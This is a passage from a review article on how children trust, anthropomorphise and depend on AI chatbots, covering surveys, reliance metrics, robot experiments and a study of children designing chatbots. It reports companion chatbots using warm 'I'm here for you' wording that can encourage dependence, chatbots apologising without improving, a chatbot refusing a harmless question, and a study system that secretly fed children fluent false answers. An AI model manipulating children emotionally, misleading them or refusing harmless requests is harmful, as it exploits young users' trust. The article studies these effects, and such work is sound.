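# Children's trust in AI chatbots: how design shapes belief, attributed feelings and dependence

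## What calibrated trust, anthropomorphism and over-reliance mean for children who use AI

Children and teenagers ask AI chatbots questions, get homework help from them and, less often, talk to them for company or comfort. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce likely continuations of what the user types. The replies are fluent even when they are wrong, and often friendly whatever the subject. Parents, designers and lawmakers therefore want to know how much children believe chatbots, whether children think chatbots have feelings, and how much children come to depend on them. Research on these questions is new. Many studies are small or last a single session, and some tested only adults.

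### The systems and their young users

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, handles many tasks, and some people also use it for company. An AI companion, such as Character.AI, is a chatbot built or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for families, says in a tip sheet from Children and Screens that companions remember conversations and adapt to the user's personality, so their output can seem like empathy. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri respond to spoken requests through a speaker or phone. Some social media apps have their own chatbots, such as Snapchat's My AI, and some toy makers put a conversational system inside a doll or robot. A product's category doesn't always match how a child uses it. For example, a 12-year-old who confides in ChatGPT is using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion.

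In June 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents for interface, a Berlin non-profit. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) considers the results alongside a European proposal to impose duties on chatbots that minors use. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%. In this age group, 23% regularly used AI inside social media and 16% regularly used AI companions, although the terms of most of these services bar children under 13. Weekly use of any kind of generative AI reached 56% among 11- and 12-year-olds, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026).

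American children start even earlier. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had ever used one. Weekly use was 26% among those aged 9 to 12 and 47% among teenagers. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds and 66% of those aged 16 and 17 use AI. Ofcom's figures cover AI tools generally, so they are not exactly comparable with the American ones.

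These figures don't cover toys; YouGov, for example, left them off its list of systems. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication of toy use. They asked 289 Italian pupils aged 9 to 11 which tools they had ever used. Alexa had 152 users, Siri 135, and ChatGPT or something similar 124. Only 25 children had used an educational robot such as Cozmo or Bee-Bot, and Bee-Bot does not converse.

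Estimates of how many children go to chatbots for comfort depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 47% for fun or entertainment. Ofcom similarly found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". But in a survey of some 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

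Timing explains little of that gap, because the two American surveys overlapped. The sample may explain some of it, because the students in The Jed Foundation's *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity. The wording probably explains more. A 17-year-old interviewed by NPR asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many. JED's category seems to fit her because she is overwhelmed, but she might well tell Pew that she had never sought emotional support. The country matters too. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that about a third of teenagers in the United States and Brazil frequently use chatbots to role-play, express feelings or socialise, compared with 10 to 15% in France.

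Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean attachment. Only 11% of American teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and when Common Sense Media asked young people which one platform they could not live without, 4% named ChatGPT. Companion chatbots may be different. In the French survey, 59% of their users felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of users of general-purpose tools. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, since the question only measured how users felt about the time they spent.

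### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Much of this research uses a definition of trust from work on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The definition also fits a child using a chatbot. Trust would hardly matter to a pupil who already knew the causes of the First World War, but one who asks a chatbot about them has a goal, cannot be sure the reply is right, and could lose a mark or misunderstand the topic if it is wrong.

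Ragone and colleagues define trustworthiness as a system's actual qualities, such as competence, reliability, fairness and transparency, and trust as how the child perceives them. A friendly voice can make a child trust a system more without making it more trustworthy. A child who once caught the system in a mistake can also keep refusing to use it after it becomes more accurate.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, where points above the line represent overtrust and points below it represent distrust. In an example of overtrust, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In an example of distrust, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the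 benefits. A child's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is for the task at hand, so that the child accepts good answers and doubts bad ones.

Calibrated trust in that sense requires more than the right average level of trust. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. Functional specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. A child with high functional specificity might rely on a voice assistant for the weather but ask an adult about a rash.

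Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs feed the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a 14-year-old may have little faith in a chatbot's essay but hand it in anyway because it is late and they are tired. A low score on a trust questionnaire therefore does not show that a child relies on a system sparingly.

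### Believing, attributing feelings, depending

When people talk about children and AI, they often use "trust" to mean three different things: believing what a system outputs, thinking it has feelings, and depending on it.

Belief here refers to whether a child believes a chatbot's answers. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output, or leaving work to it, when the system is wrong or when the child needed to do the work. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is correct and useful.

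Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or awareness to something that is not human. Children can think a machine is kind without thinking it is clever. Emotional dependence is needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that being without it causes distress or it takes the place of other people. Occasional use for comfort does not qualify. One of the Italian pupils told Ragone and colleagues that ChatGPT had consoled her when her best friend no longer wanted to be with her. Her remark shows that she found comfort, but not whether she thought the system felt sorry for her or whether she would have missed it the following week.

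Trust, anthropomorphism and over-reliance can each occur without the others. A six-year-old may be sure that a talking toy gets lonely at night and still correct its facts about dinosaurs. A teenager may know that a companion has no feelings and still be miserable when the app is down. Someone else may copy every answer from ChatGPT and think of it as a calculator. The three also influence one another, since warmth can make a reply more persuasive, and a child who confides in a system has more chances to take its advice. A study that measures only one of them provides little evidence about the others.

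Designers can try to influence each of these. A relational style uses warm, first-person wording that promises commitment, such as "I am here for you". A transparent style uses kind but informational wording and says that the system has no feelings. A disclosure tells the user, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to an AI and not a person. Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, which a company can use if it wants to treat a 12-year-old differently from an adult.

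### Counting reliance

Belief in answers is the easiest of the three to put into numbers, because someone can check the answers. Two conditional probabilities do the work:

- Over-reliance = P(accept | AI wrong), the share of wrong answers that the child accepts.
- Under-reliance = P(reject | AI right), the share of right answers that the child rejects.

Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions, 15 of them correctly. Ana accepts 14 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Ben, who is warier, accepts 12 right answers and 1 wrong one. Carla and Dev each accept 15 answers, but different ones.

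| Child | Right answers accepted (of 15) | Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 4 | 80% | 7% |
| Ben | 12 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Carla | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dev | 10 | 5 | 100% | 33% |

Ana makes the right decision on 15 of 20 answers, accepting 14 good ones and rejecting 1 bad one. A child who accepted every answer without reading it would also get 15 right. Ben gets 16 right, but most of his mistakes are rejecting good answers, while most of Ana's are accepting bad ones.

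Carla and Dev show that a trust rating doesn't measure how well a child tells good answers from bad ones. Both accept 75% of the chatbot's answers, which matches its accuracy, and both might truthfully tell a researcher that they trust it "quite a lot". But Carla accepts every correct answer and rejects every error, while Dev accepts every error and rejects a third of the correct answers. To see this difference, a researcher has to know which answers were right and observe which ones each child accepted.

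Ofcom's survey also asked about trust without checking whether it was warranted. Of British AI users aged 13 to 17, 40% said they would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less. Either group could be better calibrated, depending on how reliable the articles are. Ofcom did test teenagers' confidence in recognising AI-generated content, and a quarter of those who felt confident failed to identify the AI-generated image they saw. The test used only one image, and recognising an AI-generated image is a different skill from judging a chatbot's answers.

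The best level of trust also changes when the system does. If Ana and Ben keep the same habits over 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, Ana makes 25 mistakes and Ben makes 20. If an update raises accuracy to 95%, Ana makes about 10 mistakes and Ben still makes 20, 19 of which are refusals of good answers. Ben's caution is now the worse habit if every mistake is equally serious, but often they aren't. Accepting one wrong answer about a medicine can do more harm than needlessly refusing a great many answers about capital cities, so it can still be worth checking a very accurate system when the stakes are high. Higher accuracy also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because it can only be measured on wrong answers. When there are five of them, as here, each decision about one changes the result by 20 percentage points.

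These two probabilities measure only part of over-reliance. A pupil who has ChatGPT write a flawless essay scores zero for over-reliance because they have accepted nothing false, but they have still skipped the work the essay was meant to make them do. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as what the pupil can later write without help.

The measures also don't carry over from facts to feelings. A 15-year-old told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" and whether his grade average would still be fine. A chatbot can work out the average if he types in his marks, but the first question has no answer key, and a soothing reply, however welcome, gives him no new information about the test. When a companion chatbot says "I missed you", accuracy matters much less than whether the child takes the words as a report of a feeling or a promise of loyalty. A good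 record in arithmetic is no evidence of feeling or loyalty. This is functional specificity again, and it may be harder for a child than for a pilot, because the same friendly voice does the arithmetic and offers the sympathy.

### Measuring trust in children

Most questionnaires about trust in machines are written for adults. Ragone and colleagues tried one on children at a single Italian primary school, then developed their own, called K-AI Trust. Their work shows why the adult scale failed and how much development its replacement still needs.

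They began with the Propensity to Trust questionnaire, which measures a person's general tendency to trust technology. With teachers' help, they simplified it, translated it into Italian and replaced "machines", a word that puzzled the children, with computers and voice assistants. All 289 pupils answered its six items on a five-point scale. Their answers were not very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 the more consistently people answer questions about the same thing, was .60, and researchers usually want at least .70. Part of the problem was the negatively worded item, "For the most part, I distrust computers or systems like Alexa, Siri". Children had to disagree with it to show high trust, and their responses to it bore almost no relation to their other answers. Removing it raised alpha only to .64. Items such as "My tendency to trust computers is high" are also hard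 for a nine-year-old, who has to observe a trait in herself, name it and grade it. The five remaining items did pass a test of whether they reflect one underlying attitude, with excellent figures, but that test is easy to pass when answers correlate as weakly as these did.

The researchers designed the new questionnaire to measure what children think just after using an AI system. They had 85 of the pupils speak to ChatGPT-4o on a laptop in the school's entrance hall for a few minutes and ask it at least two maths questions, anything from 2 + 7 to 2345 × 569. Noise and odd phrasing sometimes caused wrong answers, which surprised or amused the children. The pupils then answered concrete questions such as "Do you think that smart systems like ChatGPT are useful?" After revising the items, the researchers gave a nine-item version to 85 children, largely the same ones, following another session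 with an AI system. Alpha was .72, which is acceptable.

The abstract describes the results as support for a single dimension of trust, but the key test supports this less strongly than the wording suggests. That test, a confirmatory factor analysis, checks whether one underlying quantity can account for the correlations among the answers. For the seven items the researchers kept, the comparative fit index was .84 and the error measure RMSEA was .13. By common rules of thumb, the first should be at least .90 and the second below .08. Ragone and colleagues themselves call the fit poor, and kept the one-factor model partly because a two-factor version did no better. The sample of 85 children, all from one school, is also small for this kind of analysis.

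The content of the items is also a problem. "Do you think intelligent systems can make mistakes?" has a correct answer, yes, so however it is scored, it mixes what a child knows with how much the child trusts. Another item is about whether children would trust systems more if they knew how the systems worked, which concerns trust they might have in other circumstances. "I don't know" is the middle option on the items about safety, privacy and usefulness, and it scores 3 points out of 5.

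That last detail makes the main result hard to interpret. Average scores across the three questionnaires were 2.83, 2.72 and 3.03, and Ragone and colleagues conclude that the children neither over-trusted nor distrusted AI. But a score near 3 may come from a child who has thought about it and trusts AI moderately, or from one who has no idea. More fundamentally, the researchers did not record which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and whether the child who heard them believed them, so we cannot place any child above or below Lee and See's diagonal. Answers to a simpler question from the start of the project, whether what a voice assistant says is always true, are easier to interpret. About half the pupils chose "sometimes", 17% said yes, 18% said no, and 14% had never thought about it. "Sometimes" is correct, but knowing this does not help a child spot which replies are false.

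The general tendency to trust technology did not predict trust after the session either (a correlation of –.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Ragone and colleagues think this is because the two questionnaires measure different things. They may be right, but the adapted adult scale was so unreliable that it was unlikely to correlate strongly with any measure.

Ragone and colleagues recommend adding observation and trust games, in which children act on their trust instead of describing it. Developmental psychologists have studied children's trust in people this way for years. A child hears one person give right answers and another give wrong ones, and the researchers then watch whom the child believes about something new. Psychologists use the term selective trust for the way children in these experiments choose whom to believe, based on cues such as past accuracy, expertise and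 kindness.

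## How children decide whether to believe a machine

Koenig, Clement and Harris ran selective-trust experiments with human informants in 2004, and later studies, such as *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, included machines. Most of those machines were small robots and most of the children were between three and nine, so there is much less evidence about chatbots or teenagers.

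### The experiment, step by step

The version for preschoolers usually goes like this:

1. The child watches two informants name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One gets every name right and the other gets every name wrong. The child knows these words and can spot the errors.
2. The researcher shows the child an unfamiliar object and asks which informant the child would like to ask about it.
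3. The informants give the object different made-up names, such as "gobi" and "danu", and the child says which name is right.

The names are made up, so children can't already know them, and the informants' past accuracy is the only useful guide. A child who ignored it would side with the accurate informant about half the time, so researchers check whether a group of children does so clearly more often. In another version, each child meets only one informant, either accurate or inaccurate, and researchers count how often the child accepts its new words.

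With people, children use other cues too. They notice whether a speaker actually saw the thing in question, and whether the speaker is a knowledgeable adult or a naive child, according to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press. They also favour nice people, and believe confident adults only if the confidence has proved justified, as Young (2020) explains in *What makes a good robot teacher?*

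Children weigh these cues differently as they grow. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), reviewing earlier work, describes three-year-olds as ready to trust a consistently accurate speaker but slow to forgive mistakes, and children from about four as more flexible. Four-year-olds will still learn from a teacher who is sometimes wrong, as long as the teacher is also sometimes right. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that preschoolers also keep trusting someone who admits to not knowing some things.

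This may not apply to machines. A child might think of a robot as being like a calculator, which is never wrong, or like a toaster, which sometimes burns the toast (OUPblog).

### Robots with good and bad records

In a study published in 2020 and described by Young, Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman of the University of Michigan showed 60 three-year-olds videos of two small humanoid Nao robots. One robot named familiar objects correctly and the other got them all wrong. When the robots later disagreed about unfamiliar objects, the children tended to believe the one that had been right. This preference was stronger among children who thought the robots could think and make decisions.

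Brink and Wellman then showed 47 other three-year-olds two faceless blobs, which they called machines. Each blob spoke in the robots' voice from the first study when a hand pulled a string. The children could tell which machine had been right, but they did not consistently believe what it said about new objects. Young concludes that at this age "evidence of accuracy alone is not enough". That may be so, but the blobs also differed from the robots in that they had no faces, did not interact with the woman in the video, and needed someone to pull a string. Any of these differences could explain the result.

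Slightly older children seem to need fewer human-like cues. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) tested preschoolers with informants that did not speak. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot even though it showed few signs of having a mind of its own. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment that found a similar age difference, and much the same results with a truck-shaped robot as with a humanoid one.

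A machine's social behaviour can also sway young children. In *Young children treat robots as informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016) had two robots tell three- to five-year-olds about unfamiliar animals. The children were more receptive to the robot whose body language responded more closely to what they did, although this was no evidence that it knew more about animals. A chatbot replies promptly to everything a child types and may gain unearned trust in the same way, but the experiment did not test text replies.

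Other experiments compare a robot directly with a person. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six online videos of a human and a robot naming objects. When only one of the two had been accurate before, children tended to believe that one. When both had been accurate, they tended to favour the robot. They also tended to prefer the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. The condition in which both were accurate is the most relevant to a child with an accurate chatbot and a well-informed parent. But a robot in a video is a novelty, and the preference might fade as children get used to it.

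In that study, the younger children preferred the robot more strongly, and the older ones leaned more towards the human. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant...* (2024), Li and Yow tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five, each of whom saw only one informant. The younger children were more lenient towards a human who had been wrong than towards a robot that had been wrong. Despite the apparent conflict, the two results can both be true, because a child may prefer a robot to a person when both are right and still forgive people more readily. Neither study supports a simple rule that children trust machines more, or less, as they get older.

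### Losing trust and restoring it

Di Dio and colleagues studied how trust changed during a game. On separate days, 94 Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 played with a human and with a Nao robot. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed first, then the child. The researchers set the doll's positions in advance so that the partner guessed correctly until the child trusted it, then incorrectly, then correctly again. They counted trust as established once the child copied three guesses in a row, and as lost once the child went against three in a row. Each phase lasted at most ten rounds.

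Children's tendency to trust, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 1.19 points lower in the last phase than in the first. Trust was therefore harder to restore than to establish, equally so for the robot and the human. Three-year-olds followed their partners more than the older children did.

The study provides only limited evidence for the age reversal it is also cited for, in which three-year-olds trusted the human more and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. The reversal appeared only after the researchers adjusted for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. Among three-year-olds, the gap was 1.04 points with a standard error of 0.67, which chance could easily produce. The gap among seven-year-olds, 1.33 points with a standard error of 0.56, is more convincing.

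Children with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to follow the partner less, which also shows that this game measures something different from belief in an expert. They had good reason to follow it less, because the partner couldn't see where the doll was either and its correct guesses were luck.

In a study closer to a teaching situation, Flanagan and colleagues had 168 American children aged four to seven play an online word game with either a woman or a Nao robot, both shown in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an object, the child chose a name, and the game immediately showed which was right. The partner was correct in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

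In the first round, 62% of children followed the robot and 61% followed the woman, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. After one error, 57% to 68% still followed, depending on the condition. After two errors, 25% to 43% did, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, except that only 7% followed a woman who had laughed and said she had given them the wrong answer on purpose.

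Older children trusted their partners less throughout, even while the partners were right. But they stayed more willing to follow a robot that apologised than a woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children may see a person's apology as merely good manners but a robot's as sincere. The difference between robot and woman comes from an exploratory analysis and is imprecise, with the odds of following the robot anywhere from 1.1 to 10 times as high. After apologising, the robot gave a wrong answer every time. Chatbots often apologise when users correct them, and a child who takes this as a sign of improvement could trust them for longer than their accuracy justifies.

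This study also weakens the evidence for the link that Brink and Wellman found between trusting a robot and believing it has a mind. Children who thought the robot could think or knew good from bad did not trust it more overall, but children who thought it knew the answers to many questions did.

### Which machine for which question

Children's trust in machines varies widely by topic. In *Children's trust in and learning from digital voice assistants* (2022), Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch found that children favoured voice assistants for facts but not for personal information. In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi group this result with similar findings that children tend to prefer technology for pure facts, history and questions about machines, but not for emotional or moral matters, biology or psychology. This selectivity is a form of what Lee and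 See call functional specificity, which they consider part of calibrated trust.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi suspected that these preferences depend on what kind of mind children think a machine has. They showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. They described one robot as able to think, remember and make choices, another as able to feel happy, sad or loving, and a third as able to feel hunger and pain. Some children also heard about a robot that could do none of these things.

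The clearest ratings come from the second of three studies, in which the researchers also told the 96 children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood. The scale ran from 0 to 3.

| Robot | Smart | Nice | Would like to learn from it | Would like to be friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Has emotions | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Has bodily feelings | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
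| None of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

Children most wanted to learn from the robot that researchers had told them could think but not feel. They thought the emotional robot was nicer, but they did not conclude that it knew more. They were as keen to befriend the thinking robot as the emotional one.

In the third study, 96 more children chose between the thinking robot and the emotional one. When the robots gave an object different names, children older than about seven and a half preferred the thinking robot's answer, while younger children showed no reliable preference. When asked whose example to follow in sharing stickers, toys or cookies, children of all ages chose each robot about equally often. Six-year-olds may therefore be less able than eight-year-olds to separate a machine's warmth from its knowledge. However, the children only heard descriptions of the robots, and a chatbot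 that talks fluently about both facts and feelings doesn't fit clearly into either type.

A University of Michigan study by Murugavel and Girouard, presented in a student symposium talk called *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Of these children, 98% chose a doctor over a chatbot, 96% chose a doctor over "a grownup", and 60% chose the grownup over the chatbot.

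Murugavel and Girouard conclude that children prefer humans for health questions. The preference for doctors is clear, but only a modest majority preferred other adults, and 40% would rather have asked the chatbot. That choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good chatbot may be a better source on a rash than a randomly chosen adult. The children explained their choices by the credibility of the source (38%), their beliefs about technology (29%), what people can and cannot do (19%) and how comfortable they would be with a person (19%). The study shows whom children would ask, but because it gave them no health advice, it doesn't show whether they would believe a wrong reply.

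### Trying out a chatbot at school

For *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) watched 63 pupils use a real chatbot at an American public school in 2023. Twenty-three were first graders, aged about seven, and 40 were in grades six to eight. The chatbot answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and sneakers, using an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Each session lasted three to ten minutes.

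Some pupils tested the chatbot by asking it things they already knew. A seventh grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, and when it answered correctly, she decided she could rely on it. Another pupil kept repeating his questions, possibly to see whether the replies would become more detailed. When he asked about the television show *Dinosaur Train*, the chatbot refused to discuss it because it only answered questions about dinosaurs, but it recognised the show when he asked again.

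The first pupil's test was her own version of the opening step of a selective-trust experiment. The strategy is sensible, but children can only check what they already know, which is often common knowledge that a language model is likely to get right. Correct answers about T. rex are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about an obscure dinosaur.

Vahedian Movahed and Martin report a high level of trust, but only 31 pupils completed the recorded survey. All 13 seventh graders among them said they trusted the chatbot, five of them as much as a teacher or friend. Three sixth graders were unsure. One of the chatbot's creators guided the pupils, which may have encouraged polite answers. Trust was lower outside factual questions, with only about half of the pupils saying they would tell it a secret or ask it for advice.

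### Children who build their own chatbots

In the studies so far, children judged machines that adults had made. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, asked children to build a trustworthy one. The 115 participants, aged about 8 to 18, made 119 chatbots. They wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and set four sliders to low, medium or high:

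- Confidence controlled how sure the chatbot sounded. At low it used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and at high it used phrases such as "The answer is...".
- Transparency controlled how openly it explained its sources, reasoning and limits.
- Formality controlled whether its language was casual or precise.
- Assertiveness controlled how firmly it kept to an answer when the user disagreed.

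The system also inserted errors into the chatbot's replies. A separate language model graded each set-up for clarity, specific constraints and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the reply to be factually wrong but still fluent and in character. The children could not switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. The errors stopped when the set-up improved.

The sliders started at 2, on a scale from 1 to 3. The final settings differed by group:

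| Group | Chatbots | Mean confidence | Mean transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 2 and 3, summer school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Ages 10 to 13, summer camp | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| Ages 14 to 18, online course | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups made their chatbots sound more confident than the 14- to 18-year-olds did, and the oldest group chose more transparency. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger children may take a confident tone as a sign of trustworthiness. But they warn that the groups differed in more than age. The youngest had daily lessons for three weeks, the middle group had two days of camp, and the oldest met online over six weeks. The oldest group also had only 15 students. On its own, the table is therefore weak evidence about development, but it is a reason to run a controlled study.

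Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds built, five were designed to give wrong answers and five to give nonsense or go off topic. One child who had built a science chatbot and one that gave false answers called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". Ozturk and colleagues argue that for some children trust means that a system fulfils its purpose, whether or not its answers are true.

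The paper supports this idea mainly with that one child's remark. The child may have meant only that the false chatbot did what it was designed to do, and needn't have believed what it said. Another child, who had turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a deliberately wrong chatbot, explained that it had to seem sure of itself even when it was wrong. The same child set confidence to medium on a study chatbot so that it would accept corrections. This child understood that a chatbot can sound confident without being correct.

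The 10- to 13-year-olds' academic chatbots averaged 2.69 for confidence, compared with 2.13 for the older students', so the joke chatbots don't explain the younger children's high settings. The school subjects may explain part of the gap, because the younger group built many maths tutors, and maths often suits a direct answer. In surveys, the campers reported knowing more about AI errors after the workshop than before, so they did not choose a confident tone simply because nobody had warned them.

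Older students more often linked trust to a chatbot admitting its limits. One student had found that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness was "kind of stubborn" when corrected, and that medium settings fixed this. The youngest children did not give interviews, but their teachers kept notes. In one class, children discussed a chatbot that played a character from a shared story and decided they could not trust him because he had eaten an entire picnic. They judged him by his conduct, as they might reasonably judge a friend, but this is a poor way to judge whether a chatbot's information is reliable.

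The design of the hidden errors may have misled some children about how well rules prevent mistakes. A camper whose chatbot kept making things up added a rule that it should always double-check its information, and said that this "helped a lot". Adding rules could stop these errors because the system inserted errors only when the set-up was vague, but an ordinary chatbot can still be wrong after a user tells it to double-check. Students revised the rules more than any other part of their chatbots, accounting for 31% of all changes.

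Ozturk and colleagues also used a language model to score 1,568 messages from 61 of the chatbots on how well they followed their makers' designs. Only 45% of the messages adequately served the chatbot's stated purpose, and the hobby chatbots made by 10- to 13-year-olds scored worst overall. Children therefore often trusted their chatbots more than this performance justified.

### Do children overtrust AI?

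Experiments that test whether children accept a machine's wrong answers have had mixed results, although researchers often say that children overtrust AI. Ozturk and colleagues, for example, cite earlier studies in which children judged voice assistants to be more intelligent than they are, but overestimating a machine's intelligence is different from accepting its wrong answers.

Children often lose trust quickly when a machine makes obvious mistakes. In Flanagan's word game, their trust collapsed after two errors, and the older children were more sceptical than a comparison group of 168 adults. Most children followed an unknown robot in the first round, which was reasonable because its suggestion was the only clue they had.

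Children also sometimes follow machines that are plainly wrong. In a study led by Anna-Lisa Vollmer at Bielefeld University, children often gave in to "peer pressure" from robots, according to 2SER's *Children have more faith in robot's intelligence than their own*. This influence is worrying, but a child may go along with a group without believing it, and pressure from a chatbot on a phone is different from pressure from robots in the same room.

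The robot experiments are hard to apply to chatbots mainly because a good chatbot seldom makes an obvious mistake. The inaccurate robots called familiar things by the wrong names, or failed several times in a row while a buzzer sounded at each error. If a chatbot gets 95% of answers right and its mistakes are scattered at random, a child who asks three questions has an 86% chance of seeing no mistakes, and one who asks ten has a 60% chance. In the school trial, 37 of the 63 pupils asked three questions or fewer. Children who ask only questions they can already answer are even less likely to catch an error.

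If a chatbot is usually right, a child who has tracked its record would be right to trust it most of the time, but couldn't use that record to tell which answer was wrong. In the classic experiment, a second informant offers a different name for the object, whereas a child alone with a chatbot usually hears only one answer.

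## Why children attribute feelings and minds to chatbots

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi told the children in their experiments which robots could think and which could feel. Nobody tells children this when they open a chatbot, so they have to work out what it is from how it behaves, and many decide that it has at least part of a mind. People of all ages do the same with pets, plants and machines, so psychologists usually explain children's ideas about chatbots with a theory about people in general.

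### Knowledge, prediction and company

In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of why people see a mind in some things and not in others, and why some people do so more readily. They attributed these differences to what people know about humans, their wish to predict how things will behave, and their wish for company.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use this knowledge to interpret things that puzzle them. Epley and his co-authors call it elicited agent knowledge. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, divide it into what people know from being themselves and what they have learned about others. This knowledge comes to mind most easily when a thing resembles a person, as a chatbot does in conversation. It takes turns, answers in full sentences, often has a name and calls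 itself "I".

In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that people rate a machine as more thoughtful and intelligent once it has a voice. Similarly, people who read a transcript of someone's speech rate the speaker as less thoughtful than people who hear it do. If children react in the same way, a talking toy should seem to them to have more of a mind than a chatbot they read on a screen, even when the same language model writes the words.

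The wish to understand and predict is called effectance motivation. Treating a thing as a person helps satisfy that wish by explaining its unexpected behaviour. Some of the Scottish children interviewed for *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) thought that Alexa went silent after someone shouted at it because it was sulking. Chatbots may also puzzle children by answering the same question differently on two days, refusing a harmless request or suddenly losing track of the conversation.

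Sociality motivation is the wish for company. According to this theory, people who lack human contact should be the most inclined to see a mind in a machine. A chatbot's friendly wording, memory of earlier conversations and availability at any hour all appeal to this wish. A lonely child may therefore be more likely both to turn to a companion chatbot and to believe that it cares. However, this is a prediction from a theory that predates these chatbots.

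Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, looked for such features in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. In early 2025, Bhat tried ten prompts on each, ranging from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely". Claude's reply to loneliness included "I'm here for you" and "you matter". Other features were personal names, recall of what the user had said, and text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. Language models produce text piece by piece, so an app may just be showing the pieces as they arrive. Bhat and Long's view that the gradual text is technically unnecessary, because the full reply is usually ready almost at once, is therefore too simple. Whatever the reason for the delay, a child could take it for thinking. The audit did not test how users interpreted any of these features.

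### What 35 studies of children and chatbots found

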